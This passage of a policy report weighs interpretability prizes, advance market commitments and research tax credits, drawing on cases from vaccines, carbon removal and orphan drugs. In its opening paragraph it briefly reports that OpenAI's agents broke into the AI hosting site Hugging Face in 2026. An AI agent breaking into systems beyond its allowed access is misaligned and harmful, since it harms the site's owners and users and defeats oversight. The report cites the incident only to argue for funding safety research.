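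Americans for Responsible Innovation argued for the bill in *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026. The group called the bill a first step and said that only the federal government could fund this research with enough scale and consistency. A $10 million competition would provide neither, so the argument better supports a long-running programme.

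PolicySoup, a site that tracks legislation, still showed the bill with the Senate's homeland security committee on 1 September 2026.

### The AI Grand Challenges Act

The *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (S. 3809) comes closer to requiring a target specific enough to award a prize for. For each challenge it selected, the National Science Foundation would have to publish a well-defined problem, success metrics and a procedure for validating results. Each winner would receive at least $1 million.

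But the Foundation would not have to select an interpretability challenge. There are 16 categories, including agriculture and space, and the last lists interpretability as one of eight properties, along with privacy and bias mitigation. Cancer is the only subject the Foundation must cover, and each winner there would get at least $10 million. The $1 million minimum would also rule out small prizes for replications.

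The bill includes no appropriation. It would let the Foundation accept money from other agencies, companies and non-profits, but bar it from considering their support when choosing winners. This protects the judging better than the choice of topic. An AI company could offer to fund a challenge that suited its own research plans, and the Foundation, with no budget for prizes, would find it hard to refuse.

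The sponsors reintroduced the bill on 9 February 2026 after an earlier version, introduced in 2024, failed to advance in either chamber, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes for using AI to solve*. AIP, a physics organisation that tracks science bills, listed no further action in the Senate as of 10 June. The House Science Committee passed a package of AI bills that month, but the House version was not among the ten it named in its announcement.

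Since 2010, a general law has let every federal agency run prize competitions that further its mission, so agencies can offer an interpretability prize without either bill. Crawford and Wulkan counted 814 competitions between 2010 and 2020, worth about $243 million, or roughly $300,000 each on average. Only 71 of them, worth $21 million, concerned AI. Both bills would add an instruction to act, and one would also permit Congress to spend up to $10 million. An agency with money already in its budget could start sooner by including an interpretability prize in the plan for new funding methods that large research agencies must submit to the White House by 19 October 2026.

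Under the general law, an agency must have the full prize money, or a written commitment for it, before it announces a competition. This reassures entrants, but it ties up money even if nobody wins the prize. If $10 million sits in reserve for five years, nobody can use it for grants in the meantime.

### Private interpretability prizes

Private funders have mostly offered small prizes, with modest results. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, invited proposals for getting an AI system to report what it knows even when a human could not check the answer. The Center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions. Its researchers judged each proposal by looking for cases in which it would fail. Nobody had a complete solution, so the Center paid for promising ideas.

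The following year, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, trained two small networks using undisclosed rules and challenged others to work out the rules from the networks. The prize was a donation of a few hundred dollars to charity. Within about three months, and with a hint from Casper, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked out the rule behind the first network, which classified images of handwritten digits. The goal was defined clearly enough to award a prize for, and researchers pursued it for almost no money, but the network was far simpler than any commercial language model.

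The deception contest that Schmidt Sciences supported in 2026 used language models, but its prize pool was also small. None of these competitions shows what a $10 million prize would achieve. They suggest that researchers will work on a well-chosen puzzle for recognition, provided they have the time and computing power.

### Teams that cannot afford to lose

A university group may think it has a good chance of winning but be unable to spend $1 million up front. Goodfire could easily find the money, and a frontier developer could also use the internals of its own models. Congress.wiki, an unofficial guide to legislation, similarly warns that S. 3336's compressed timelines and emphasis on widely used products could favour well-resourced incumbents.

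DARPA dealt with this by paying in stages. Trail of Bits, which came second in the AI Cyber Challenge, was one of the small companies that had received $1 million to take part.

An agency could divide the $10 million in the earlier example the same way. Suppose 20 teams each spend $100,000 on a first stage. The agency picks five finalists, gives each $800,000 towards the remaining $900,000 of work, and keeps $6 million for the winner. A team eliminated in the first stage loses $100,000, and a losing finalist loses $200,000 instead of $1 million. On average, a team that enters can expect to gain about $177,000 from the final, after the cost of competing in it, which is more than the $100,000 it spends on the first stage.

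The agency would spend $4 million even if every finalist failed. With only five teams in the final, the chance of success would also drop from 83% to 67%, unless the first stage identified better teams. To make up the difference, the agency would have to pick finalists with an average chance of success of 30% rather than 20%. If it cannot judge early interpretability results that well, it would get wider participation but a lower chance of success. That may still be worthwhile if the alternative is a contest that only rich companies can enter.

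### Narrow targets and secrecy

Netflix's competition from 2006 to 2009 illustrates two other common objections to prizes. It offered $1 million to the first team to predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than the company's own software. The winners did so by blending a very large number of methods. Another team matched their score but submitted about 20 minutes later and received nothing.

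In 2012 two Netflix engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, explained that the company had not used the blend of models that won the Netflix Prize, because the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. The target was measurable and hard to reach, but by then it had too little to do with what Netflix needed. An interpretability team could likewise spend years raising its score on planted flaws after this had stopped helping with real ones. An agency can reduce this risk by changing the flaws between rounds and by offering a sequence of smaller prizes, as DARPA did when it moved its driverless-car contests from the desert to city streets.

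Prizes can also discourage sharing. An interpretability researcher who finds a useful method today will often post a paper within weeks. If $10 million depended on being first, the researcher would have a good reason to delay publishing, and other teams might spend months repeating the same work.

Netflix reduced this problem by offering a $50,000 progress prize each year and requiring the winners to explain their methods publicly. Amatriain and Basilico wrote that Netflix used two methods from the first year's winning entry. The progress prize therefore gave the company more usable work than the grand prize did, at a twentieth of the cost.

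An agency could attach the same condition to each stage of an interpretability prize and ask teams to report failed approaches as well as successful ones. The leading team would lose some of its advantage by publishing, so the interim payment would have to be large enough to compensate. The agency should also write any open-source licence requirement into the rules before teams register, because federal law would otherwise let the winner keep the tool to itself.

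## Advance market commitments

Under an advance market commitment, the sponsor pays a company only when a customer buys its interpretability tool, whereas a company could win a prize without ever selling its tool. The Institute for Progress and the Federation of American Scientists fellow both proposed such a commitment in 2025, though neither specified a product or a price. Donors have used an advance market commitment to supply vaccines to poor countries, a group of companies is using one to buy carbon removal, and the British government has promised one for AI chips.

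### The parts of a commitment

A full commitment has five parts. A specification sets out what the product must do. The sponsor adds a top-up to what the customer pays for each unit. A limit on the fund or on the number of units caps the sponsor's spending. In return, the supplier accepts a price ceiling that still applies after the fund runs out. Someone other than the supplier must judge whether the product meets the specification.

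DARPA paid Stanford $2 million for winning a desert race in 2005, regardless of whether anyone wanted to buy its car. Under an advance market commitment, Stanford would have had to build cars and find customers to earn the money. *Using Advance Market Commitments for Public Purpose Technology Development*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, compares the risks of a commitment to those of a prize, since the supplier bears the cost of failure in both cases. Unlike a prize, a commitment gives the product real users, whose experience can help improve it.

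An ordinary purchase also gives a product users, but the buyer promises nothing until the product exists. By then the supplier has spent its research money, so its bargaining position is weak.

### Why the promise has to come first

In an example with invented figures, a company must spend $20 million to develop a method of auditing AI models and has a one-in-five chance of success. If it succeeds, each audit costs $50,000 to carry out, and the government wants 500 of them. To break even on average, the company has to charge $250,000 per audit. It would then make $200,000 on each one, or $100 million in all, and a one-in-five chance of $100 million is worth $20 million.

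Once the method works, however, the company cannot get its $20 million back by refusing to sell, so it is better off accepting any price above $50,000 than selling nothing. If the government is the only large buyer, it can offer $60,000 and will probably get its audits. The company would make $5 million from a method that cost $20 million, and if it foresees this, it will not start. Officials may sincerely intend to pay $250,000, but their successors will be under pressure to save money.

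Economists call this the hold-up problem. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, built the first formal model of how a commitment solves it. In their model, a donor bargains on behalf of a poor country after the supplier has already invested. If the donor binds itself beforehand, the supplier can count on the top-up. A company that cares only about money will then attempt the work if

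chance of success × units sold × (customer's price + top-up − cost per unit) ≥ development cost

The argument depends on the buyer's bargaining power. If hundreds of banks and hospitals wanted audits, none of them could force the price down to $60,000. The simpler problem for interpretability is that few customers seem to want audits of a model's internals at any price. A top-up would also raise demand, but a trustworthy test of audit quality might do so for much less money.

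### The pneumococcal vaccine

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, and the World Health Organization estimated at the time that it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries every year. Gavi, an international organisation that helps low-income countries pay for vaccines, supervised the commitment, which began in 2009.

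*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains how Gavi divided the money. Companies competed for ten-year supply contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, and each company's share of the fund matched the share of those doses it promised to supply. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, entitling each to 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

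The $225 million top-up averages 75 cents a dose over the 300 million doses in a ten-year contract, which raised a company's average revenue from $3.50 to $4.25 a dose. Gavi paid the top-up on the earliest doses, so a company received $7 for each one until it had used up its share. Recipient countries contributed 20 cents a dose.

A simple top-up on every dose would have worked less well. A company with one small factory could eventually have collected the whole $1.5 billion by selling a few million doses a year, and a second factory would only have brought the money in sooner. Under Gavi's contracts, a company had to promise more doses to get a larger share, so it had a reason to build more capacity.

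By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had received the vaccine, and suppliers were delivering more than 160 million doses a year. By 2018, coverage had reached nearly half of the children in the eligible countries, a higher share than in the rest of the world. India, by far the largest of these countries, kept coverage lower than it would have been by waiting until 2017 and then starting in only five states. Kremer and his co-authors estimate that more than 150 million children were immunised and about 700,000 lives were saved.

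These figures measure the effect of the vaccine, and the commitment may account for only part of it. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows when companies would have supplied the vaccines without the commitment, or at what price. As the best available comparison, they use the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. They calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if its coverage had risen as slowly as rotavirus coverage did.

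One pair of vaccines cannot show how much of that gap was due to the commitment. All three economists also helped design the commitment, and *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of their paper, recommends checking how robust the estimates are. The economists' best reply is that the vaccine, at the original prices, saved a year of healthy life for about $83, so the commitment would have been worthwhile even if it had only a small chance of speeding things up. Nobody can make that argument for interpretability yet, because the value of an audit is unknown.

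### Nearly finished vaccines and the $3.50 price

One criticism is that the companies had already done most of the research. A vaccine against the strains common in rich countries existed in 2007, and vaccines that covered the strains in developing countries were in late-stage trials. Kremer and his co-authors agree that these vaccines were nearly finished, but reply that the main difficulty at that stage is getting companies to build enough factories, and that companies will tend to build too few without a commitment. This is a good defence of what Gavi did, but it means the case provides very little evidence on whether a commitment can bring about research.

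Activists also complained that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. The economists answer that a sponsor has to offer the lowest price a company will accept, which may be well above the manufacturing cost. The company has to pay for its factories, and it may worry that richer countries will demand the same discount.

Offering too little would also have been a worse mistake than offering too much. Suppose donors could have used the savings from a $2 price to buy years of healthy life elsewhere for $1,638 each, a common standard for good value in these countries. The economists calculated that $2 would then have been the better offer only if the chance of companies refusing it was below 1.5%. If those years had cost $150 each, the threshold would have been about 25%.

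The activists were probably right that Gavi could have paid somewhat less. The economists concede that at least one of the two companies would probably have accepted a lower price, since both kept supplying when it fell to $2.90 a dose. In 2019 the Serum Institute of India qualified with a vaccine that it reportedly planned to sell for $2. But lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more at the time.

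Overpaying for vaccines was a small mistake because everyone knew that the vaccines saved lives. A government that buys model audits could not use this defence, because the value of the audits is unknown and overpaying for them could be as bad as getting none.

### Carbon removal

Frontier, a group of corporate buyers that includes Stripe and Google, began with a less mature technology. It committed in 2022 to buy $1 billion of carbon removal by 2030. Only a dozen or so companies were then trying to take carbon dioxide out of the air or sea and store it permanently, and there are now hundreds, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026). The buyers added $915 million in June 2026, which brought the total to $1.8 billion.

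By October 2026 they had signed contracts worth $679 million for 1,835,427 tons, an average of about $370 a ton. Frontier's *Progress*, a public dashboard, shows that suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5%, and warns that some of the rest may never arrive.

A low share of deliveries is not surprising after four years, because many suppliers still have to build their plants. Arbor, for example, won a $41 million contract for a plant in Louisiana that should open in 2028, according to Latitude Media's *Frontier just backed a startup pitching CDR plus energy to data centers*. The same article puts deliveries across the industry at about 2.5% of sales. Frontier pays for its larger contracts only on delivery, but it pays for some small early purchases in advance, so its programme includes some push funding.

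Frontier has not fixed a price or a quantity for the whole commitment. *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* explains that Frontier wants technologies with long-term potential rather than those that are cheap today. Frontier has examined more than 500 companies and negotiates with the ones it likes. A new company therefore doesn't know whether Frontier will choose it or how much Frontier will pay, which leaves some of the hold-up problem in place. In exchange, Frontier doesn't have to write a detailed specification for a technology that is still changing.

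One part of this record may encourage advocates of interpretability. In 2022 no independent registry had rules for measuring permanent carbon removal, but registries have since verified deliveries from every major method. The promise to buy may have helped bring about the measurement methods that purchases required. Interpretability researchers, however, do not agree on what they would be measuring. In carbon removal, everyone already agreed on what a ton of carbon dioxide was, and the difficulty was counting tons that had dissolved into the sea or reacted with crushed rock.

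Frontier's managers now worry most about who will buy after them. More than 350 other companies have bought almost four million tons of carbon removal since 2022, but removing enough carbon to affect the climate would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Frontier's new contracts will go to projects whose costs government policy could credibly cover later. A sponsor of interpretability audits would face the same problem on a smaller scale, since customers who buy audits only because of a top-up will stop when it ends.

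### British AI chips

In November 2025 the British government said it would be the "first customer" for promising domestic makers of AI chips. *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (Narayan, 2025), a minister's letter to a House of Lords committee, promised up to £100 million for chips that reached a performance benchmark. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) raised the sum to £150 million in its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). The government expected to award the money that summer and planned to spend another £250 million on specialised hardware later.

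DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) described the purchase as still "upcoming" at the end of July, and the first chips were due to start operating in early 2028. The government seems to have made no award by 11 November, when the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* announced an investment in the chip designer Fractile.

Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* points out that the plan does not require the chips to come from British companies, and the UK government's press release *A decisive shift to power British AI* says only that British firms are "well placed to compete". The release requires the hardware to outperform the current state of the art, without saying at which tasks or by how much. The tender documents may be more exact, but a company deciding in late 2025 whether to design a chip would have learned little from the announcements about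 what it had to achieve.

The commitment may not have changed many such decisions anyway. Fractile and another British company, Olix, had raised more than £320 million between them by June, and Fractile's November round brought in over £500 million, so private investors were evidently willing to pay for the research. The purchase might still help by giving a new chip a demanding first user. However, the government will judge the bids, and it now owns part of a company that could bid.

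The government that made the promise has also left office, and DSIT now labels the plan as a publication of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". The new government is still investing in chip companies and may well go ahead with the purchase, but a policy paper doesn't bind it as a signed contract would.

### Interpretability against the Belfer Center's conditions

The Belfer Center considers advance market commitments particularly well suited to young markets where the basic research is done, the technical milestones are understood, and enough companies are competing to provide several routes to success. It recommends them for products that a sponsor can already specify and plan for over five to seven years.

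Interpretability does not meet the condition on basic research. Nanda doubts that existing techniques are reliable, and internal tools performed poorly in AuditBench.

An agency can specify a final target, such as finding 16 of 20 planted flaws, but nobody knows which milestones would show that a team was getting closer. A few years ago, many researchers would have named a good sparse autoencoder as one.

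Competition looks better, since many kinds of organisation do interpretability research. But most people use closed models, and the developer's own team might be the only supplier for those.

Failing these conditions does not rule out a commitment, because economists first proposed commitments for products that were much further from being ready. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster had in mind vaccines for diseases such as malaria. Kremer and colleagues still think that a more distant target might bring larger benefits than the pneumococcal one did. The sponsor doesn't have to guess which approach will work, and spends little if none does. Kremer and colleagues also think that commitments should supplement grants, not replace them. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, likewise see strong promise in commitments for medicine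 but conclude that governments need to complement them.

A distant target is much harder to specify, though. For quantum computing, the Belfer Center suggests fixing the total sum and letting an industry body revise the specification as the technology advances. This would suit interpretability, where a test written in 2026 might be useless for the models of 2030. But a sponsor that can change the specification every year can take advantage of suppliers that have already invested almost as easily as one that can change the price. Through the industry body, established companies would also help set the test that decides whether newcomers get paid.

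### What the government would buy

Gavi could buy vaccines by the dose, and Frontier can buy carbon removal by the ton, but an interpretability tool is usually software, which costs almost nothing to copy. If a government topped up the price of each licence, a supplier could sell thousands of copies that nobody ran.

Paying auditors for each flaw they find would reward results more directly, but it would also encourage them to report trivial flaws and avoid well-made models. An auditor who searched a hospital's chatbot thoroughly and found no flaws would earn nothing, even though the hospital would value that result.

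A completed audit of one model is probably the best unit, because each audit requires some work and gives the customer a report it can use. The agency would still have to define "one model", because developers release many versions and their customers retrain them. A supplier could study one model properly and then sell almost the same report on 50 slightly altered copies. The agency could pay the full top-up only for the first audit of a model and much less for its variants, but it might then struggle to find 500 models worth auditing.

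Access to closed models creates another hold-up problem. After a supplier has spent $20 million on its method, a developer could demand most of the top-up in exchange for letting the supplier examine its model. The supplier would have to agree or lose the sale. The agency should therefore get developers to accept a fixed access fee before it announces the commitment.

### A $200 million fund for audits

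With those agreements in place, a commitment might look like this:

- **Specification.** A tool qualifies by passing a blind audit like the one described earlier, in which it finds at least 80% of the planted flaws and clearly beats auditors who see only behaviour.
- **Top-up.** The government adds $400,000 to the price of each audit that a customer buys from a qualifying supplier.
- **Limit.** The fund covers 500 audits, or $200 million, at a planned rate of 100 a year. A supplier that promises 40 audits a year can claim up to 40% of the fund.
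- **Price ceiling.** The customer pays no more than $100,000, and the supplier keeps to that price for five years after the fund runs out.
- **Judge.** NIST, or another body with no stake in the suppliers or the developers, runs the test.

If an audit costs $50,000 to carry out, a supplier makes $50,000 on each sale without the top-up and $450,000 with it. Over 500 audits, that is $25 million without the top-up and $225 million with it. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, each company must spend $20 million for a one-in-five chance of qualifying. Suppose also that the companies' results are independent and that those that qualify share the audits equally.

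| Top-up per audit | Size of fund | Companies that enter | Chance that at least one qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 0% |
| $150,000 | $75 million | 1 | 20% |
| $200,000 | $100 million | 3 | 49% |
| $300,000 | $150 million | 6 | 74% |
| $400,000 | $200 million | 10 | 89% |

The fund attracts ten companies at $400,000, and together they spend $200 million. As with a prize, most of the later entrants would add little if they all used the same method.

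These figures assume 500 customers. The government has promised to subsidize sales but not to buy audits itself, so suppliers bear the risk of low demand. If companies expected to sell only 250 audits, two would enter, and the chance of success would fall to 36%. The government could remove this risk by promising to buy any unsold audits for its own models, but it would lose the evidence that anyone else wanted them.

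### If no tool qualifies

If every company fails, the government keeps its $200 million, apart from the cost of running the tests, which would be at least $1.3 million by the earlier estimate. The companies lose up to $200 million and, as with an unclaimed prize, several years of their researchers' time.

The government would also find it hard to interpret the result, because the target may have been impossible, the top-up may have been too small, or companies may not have believed they would be paid. An agency could tell these apart more easily if it recorded how many companies entered and published every team's score. It would have reason to extend the deadline if ten teams came close, but should reconsider the terms if nobody entered.

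Companies have some reason to doubt that the government will pay, because American agencies generally cannot promise money that Congress has not provided. An agency could set aside the full $200 million at the start, much as it would for a prize, or it could promise to pay subject to future appropriations, in which case companies would discount the promise. If they thought the government had a 60% chance of paying the top-up, only four of the ten would enter, and the chance that at least one qualified would fall from 89% to 59%.

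### If a weak tool qualifies

A tool that finds only 60% of planted flaws could reach the 80% mark by luck, although the requirement to beat behaviour-only auditors would make this less likely.

A weak tool could also qualify because somebody lowered the standard. Kremer and colleagues expect companies with a nearly finished product to lobby for a specification that suits it and excludes their rivals. They add that once a sponsor has earmarked money for a target, the people working out the details will care more about getting a product to market than about saving the money. An agency with $200 million for interpretability and no qualifying tool after four years would be under considerable pressure to accept 70% as good enough.

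This would greatly reduce value for money. Suppose that 50 of the 500 audited models have a serious hidden flaw, and that auditors who test only behaviour would find 55% of these flaws, or 27 or 28. A tool that finds 80% would catch 40, an additional 12 or 13, at a cost to the government of about $16 million for each additional flaw. A tool that finds 60% would catch 30, an additional two or three, at about $80 million each, and the owners of the other 20 flawed models would receive falsely reassuring reports.

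Even the better tool would raise many false alarms. The earlier specification allows two for every 20 clean models. At that rate, the tool would wrongly flag 45 of the programme's 450 clean models, more than the 40 flawed models it would correctly identify. Customers could investigate the descriptions in the reports, but someone would have to pay for that work.

In theory, the customer's payment protects the government from wasting money on a product nobody wants. Kremer and his co-authors call this a market test and consider it especially important for distant targets, because a product can meet the specification and still be useless. If a disease disappears before a vaccine arrives, countries will not pay even a small share of the price, and the sponsor will not have to pay the rest. A tool built for an obsolete kind of AI model would probably fail the market test too.

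A tool that works badly on current models might still pass, because a hospital cannot easily judge the quality of an audit. The hospital might also pay $100,000 for a certificate to show its insurer, without much caring what the auditor found. The large top-up makes this worse, because a supplier could secretly refund the customer's $100,000 and still make $350,000 on the audit. The rules would have to ban such refunds, and somebody would have to check for them.

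A second test would provide better protection. The government could pay $100,000 of the top-up when the supplier completes an audit, and the other $300,000 only if the tool passes a new test with different flaws a year later. The supplier of a weak tool that passed once by luck would then rarely receive the full amount. But, as with a two-round prize, many good tools would also fail one of the tests, so the government would have to use a larger test or offer a higher top-up to keep good suppliers interested. It would also have to fix the terms of the second test before anyone started work, since otherwise it could make the test harder when payment was due.

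## Research tax credits

A research tax credit reduces a firm's tax bill in proportion to its qualifying research spending, so a government can use one to subsidise interpretability research even if it cannot write a reliable test for interpretability tools.

The Federation of American Scientists fellow proposed one credit for AI companies that do or fund interpretability research and another for businesses that adopt interpretable AI. There is good evidence on research credits, including two aimed at a single field, but much less on credits for adopters.

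### How a credit lowers the cost of research

An American company can deduct its researchers' wages from its taxable profit, as it can other business costs. At the 21% federal tax rate, a deduction of $1 million saves it $210,000. A credit reduces the tax bill directly, so a 20% research credit on the same wages would save up to $200,000 more.

The United States already has a general research credit. ITIF (2020) put the rate at 14% under the simplified version, which applies only to spending above half a company's average for the previous three years. AI companies can probably claim it for much of their interpretability work, so the fellow's proposal would change little unless Congress set a higher rate for interpretability.

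Suppose a firm spends $50 million a year on interpretability, and a new 20% credit leads it to spend $60 million. If the credit covers all of its spending, the government gives up $12 million in tax for $10 million of new research. The government gets more new research per dollar if less of the old spending qualifies, and less if the firm relabels existing work. If $4 million of the increase is ordinary debugging reclassified as interpretability, the same $12 million produces only $6 million of new research.

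| What the credit covers | Tax given up | New research | New research per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spending | $12 million | $10 million | $0.83 |
| Spending above half the old level | $7 million | $10 million | $1.43 |
| Only the increase | $2 million | $10 million | $5.00 |
| All spending, with $4 million relabelled | $12 million | $6 million | $0.50 |
| Only the increase, with $4 million relabelled | $2 million | $6 million | $3.00 |

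*Comments to Canada’s Department of Finance Regarding Scientific Research and Experimental Development* (2024), from the think tank ITIF, urged Canada to move toward paying only for increases in research spending. Such a credit needs a base from which to measure the increase. If the base follows the firm's past spending, an increase this year reduces the firm's credit in later years. Under the American rules, an extra dollar of research earns 14 cents this year, but it also raises the base by about 17 cents in each of the next three years, which costs the firm 7 cents of credit in total. The real incentive is therefore only about half the advertised rate. A fixed base avoids this, but after a few years it is a poor guide to what the firm would have spent anyway.

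When the credit covers all spending, the ratio depends mostly on how strongly firms respond. If research rises by *e* percent for each 1% fall in its cost, and the credit rate is *c*, then

new research per dollar of tax given up = *e* ÷ (1 + *e* × *c*)

In the example, *e* is 1 and *c* is 0.2, so the government gets 83 cents of research for each dollar. If *e* were 4, it would get $2.22.

### Evidence from Britain and Canada

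*Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2022) estimated this response from a change in British law. In August 2008 the government doubled the asset limit for a more generous relief from €43 million to €86 million. Companies below the limit could deduct an extra 75% of their research spending from taxable profit, and larger ones an extra 30%. At the main tax rate of 28%, the extra deduction was worth 21 pence per pound spent on research to the smaller companies and about 8 pence to the larger ones.

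The economists compared companies whose assets in 2007 were just under €86 million with those just over. The two groups had been similar, and few companies could have adjusted their 2007 accounts to fit the new limit. Companies just under the limit later filed about 76% more patents, and the effect lasted up to seven years. The extra patents were no worse than the others by measures such as later citations, so the companies had not just relabelled old work or patented trivial ideas.

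Research spending rose by about 4% for each 1% fall in its cost, although this estimate is imprecise. Over 2006 to 2011, the economists put the extra research from all the British reliefs at £2.25 billion a year, for £962 million in lost tax. That is about £2.30 for each pound. (They print a ratio of 1.3 at one point, which does not match their own figures.)

Frontier developers would probably respond much less. The relief had a clear effect only in industries where companies tend to be short of cash. In a 2020 draft, *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?*, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues reported that companies that weren't short of cash raised their research by only 1.3% for each 1% fall in cost. At that rate, a 20% credit on all research spending would produce $1.03 of additional research per dollar of credit. The relief also mainly increased research at companies that already did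 it, and led few others to start.

*Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending* (Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe, 2020) found a similar pattern in Canada, which changed the eligibility rules for its credit for small private firms in 2004. Research spending rose by 17% among the firms that benefited, and by more among those that received the credit as a cash refund because they owed no tax. Spending on contracted-out research also responded more than spending on the firms' own research staff.

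British officials reached a different conclusion about small companies. In an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a site that tracks parliamentary business, the Treasury cited estimates by the tax authority, HMRC, that each pound of tax forgone brought in £2.40 to £2.70 of research from regular claimants of the expenditure credit, which is open to large companies, and 75 pence to £1.28 from small companies claiming a deduction. From April 2023 the government raised the expenditure credit from 13% to 20% and cut the small companies' extra deduction from 130% to 86%, according to the UK government's *Additional tax relief for Research and Development intensive small and medium-sized enterprises*.

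The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look, because a company with €86 million in assets is large for a "small" company and HMRC's evaluation was more recent. But together they make it hard to assume that a credit for small interpretability firms would produce several dollars of research for each dollar of tax forgone.

Small firms' research may also pass on less knowledge to others than large firms' research does, as the economist John Lester argued in Research Money's *OECD analysis finds new evidence for balancing direct and indirect support*. His preliminary calculations supported a subsidy of 15–20% for small Canadian firms and 25–30% for large ones. If he is right, the companies that most need the money do research that benefits the public less.

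Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that the relief also led to more patents at other companies working on similar technology. In fields with up to about 200 firms, this effect was about 40% as large as the effect on a company's own patents. They could not detect any effect in larger fields. This result is also encouraging for interpretability because the field is so small.

### The orphan drug credit

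General research tax credits let firms choose what to research. Congress tried to direct research towards diseases that companies had neglected with the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which let companies take 50% of the cost of clinical trials for rare diseases off their tax bills.

To qualify under the Orphan Drug Act, a company at first had to show that its drug would be unprofitable, and few tried. In 1984 Congress replaced this condition with a limit of 200,000 American patients. *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006) found that the Act led to a 68% increase in new trials for diseases that doctors had long recognised as rare.

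That is a large response, but the subsidy was also large. If the new trials cost as much on average as the others, then for every 100 trials that companies would have run anyway, the government paid half the cost of 168. That equals the full cost of 84 trials, and it produced 68 new ones, or about 81 cents of new research per dollar of subsidy.

The number of patients was much easier to check than whether a drug would be unprofitable, but companies could still get round the limit. Some divided a common disease into narrower ones, each with fewer than 200,000 patients, which Yin calls "balkanization". A narrower definition can reflect better science, so Yin looked for signs that companies were subdividing diseases for the money. They rarely subdivided diseases that were already rare, but often subdivided those just above the limit. Doctors also prescribed the resulting drugs far more often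 than treating the small approved patient groups would require. Yin estimated that about 25% of the trials generated by the Act were for artificially subdivided diseases, and that at least 10% were trials companies would have run anyway under another name.

The credit also did least for the rarest diseases. Trials for these diseases rose soon after the Act passed and then fell back, probably because companies were finishing drugs they had shelved. *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008) explains that a credit lowers a company's costs but does not bring in more customers. Prices may have done more than the tax credit to encourage later investment in orphan drugs. RAPS, a professional body for drug regulation specialists, reported that the average list price of an orphan drug in 2014 was $118,820 per patient, about five times that of other drugs. Congress has since halved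 the credit to 25%.

A tax credit for interpretability is unlikely to work well because few customers currently pay for an explanation of a model's internals. Even at half the cost, a product with so few buyers would probably be unprofitable.

### Britain's vaccine research relief

From 2003, companies in Britain could claim extra tax relief for research into vaccines and treatments for tuberculosis, malaria and HIV/AIDS, a field with even poorer customers.

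Hardly any companies claimed the relief. HMRC's *Claims for the R&D tax credit by scheme and financial year* (2015) shows about ten claims a year until 2012–13 and fewer than ten in 2013–14. Claims for all research reliefs rose from about 6,000 to almost 19,000 over the same period.

The UK government cut the rate of vaccine research relief for small companies from 40% to 20% in 2011 and withdrew the relief from them a year later, according to Mondaq, a legal and business news site. It did so partly to make room under European state aid limits for a more generous general relief, according to the government's *Research and Development Tax Relief*. Large companies lost the vaccine relief in April 2017. Officials reasoned in the government's *Vaccine research relief* (2016) that low take-up meant the relief had little influence on companies' research decisions. They preferred direct spending,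 such as the Ross Fund for medicines and vaccines.

Low take-up is weaker evidence than the officials implied, because few companies work on malaria vaccines and ten claimants could have been most of the field. But the Treasury expected to save a negligible amount by ending the relief, so the relief cannot have been funding much research. A tax credit for interpretability would also have few claimants, and a government would need to look at how much they spent before deciding that the credit had failed.

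### Telling interpretability from debugging

Officials administering an interpretability credit would have to judge why an engineer was examining a model's internals, whereas the orphan drug credit required them to count patients.

Suppose a company's chatbot starts recommending the wrong dose of a drug. An engineer records the model's internal activity, finds a pattern that seems to cause the error and suppresses it. This could be interpretability research or a repair the company would have made anyway. The engineer uses the same tools and chips in either case.

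A general research credit has a similar problem at the boundary between research and routine work. An interpretability credit would add a second boundary, between interpretability and a company's other research. Work on both sides of this second boundary already qualifies for the general credit, so reclassifying a project as interpretability would raise its credit rate. A developer that spent $1 billion a year testing and improving its models could reclassify 1% of that work and report $10 million of new interpretability research, the same increase as in the earlier example.

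Tax authorities have struggled with less subtle cases. A study of Chinese companies, cited by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, attributed about 30% of the extra research reported under a tax incentive to relabelling. The UK government found companies set up to collect cash credits without doing any legitimate research. It planned to cap each company's cash payment at three times its payroll taxes, since a fraudulent company usually has few employees. That would not catch a real AI company that has hundreds of engineers and overstates how much of their time goes to qualifying research.

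Stricter checks also put off honest firms. British claims fell by 26% in 2023–24, to 46,950. A tax advisers' association quoted in Tax Adviser thought some genuine claimants had given up because of the complexity or the cost of defending a claim.

A tax authority could distinguish interpretability research from debugging more easily if it required evidence that debugging does not usually produce. It could ask for a written claim about how the model works, an experiment that changes the model's internals to test the claim, and publication of the result. These conditions would exclude most debugging, and publication would let other researchers challenge weak claims. They would also exclude some good research on closed models, whose developers may not want to publish. The tax authority would also need staff who could understand the papers.

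### Who could use the credit

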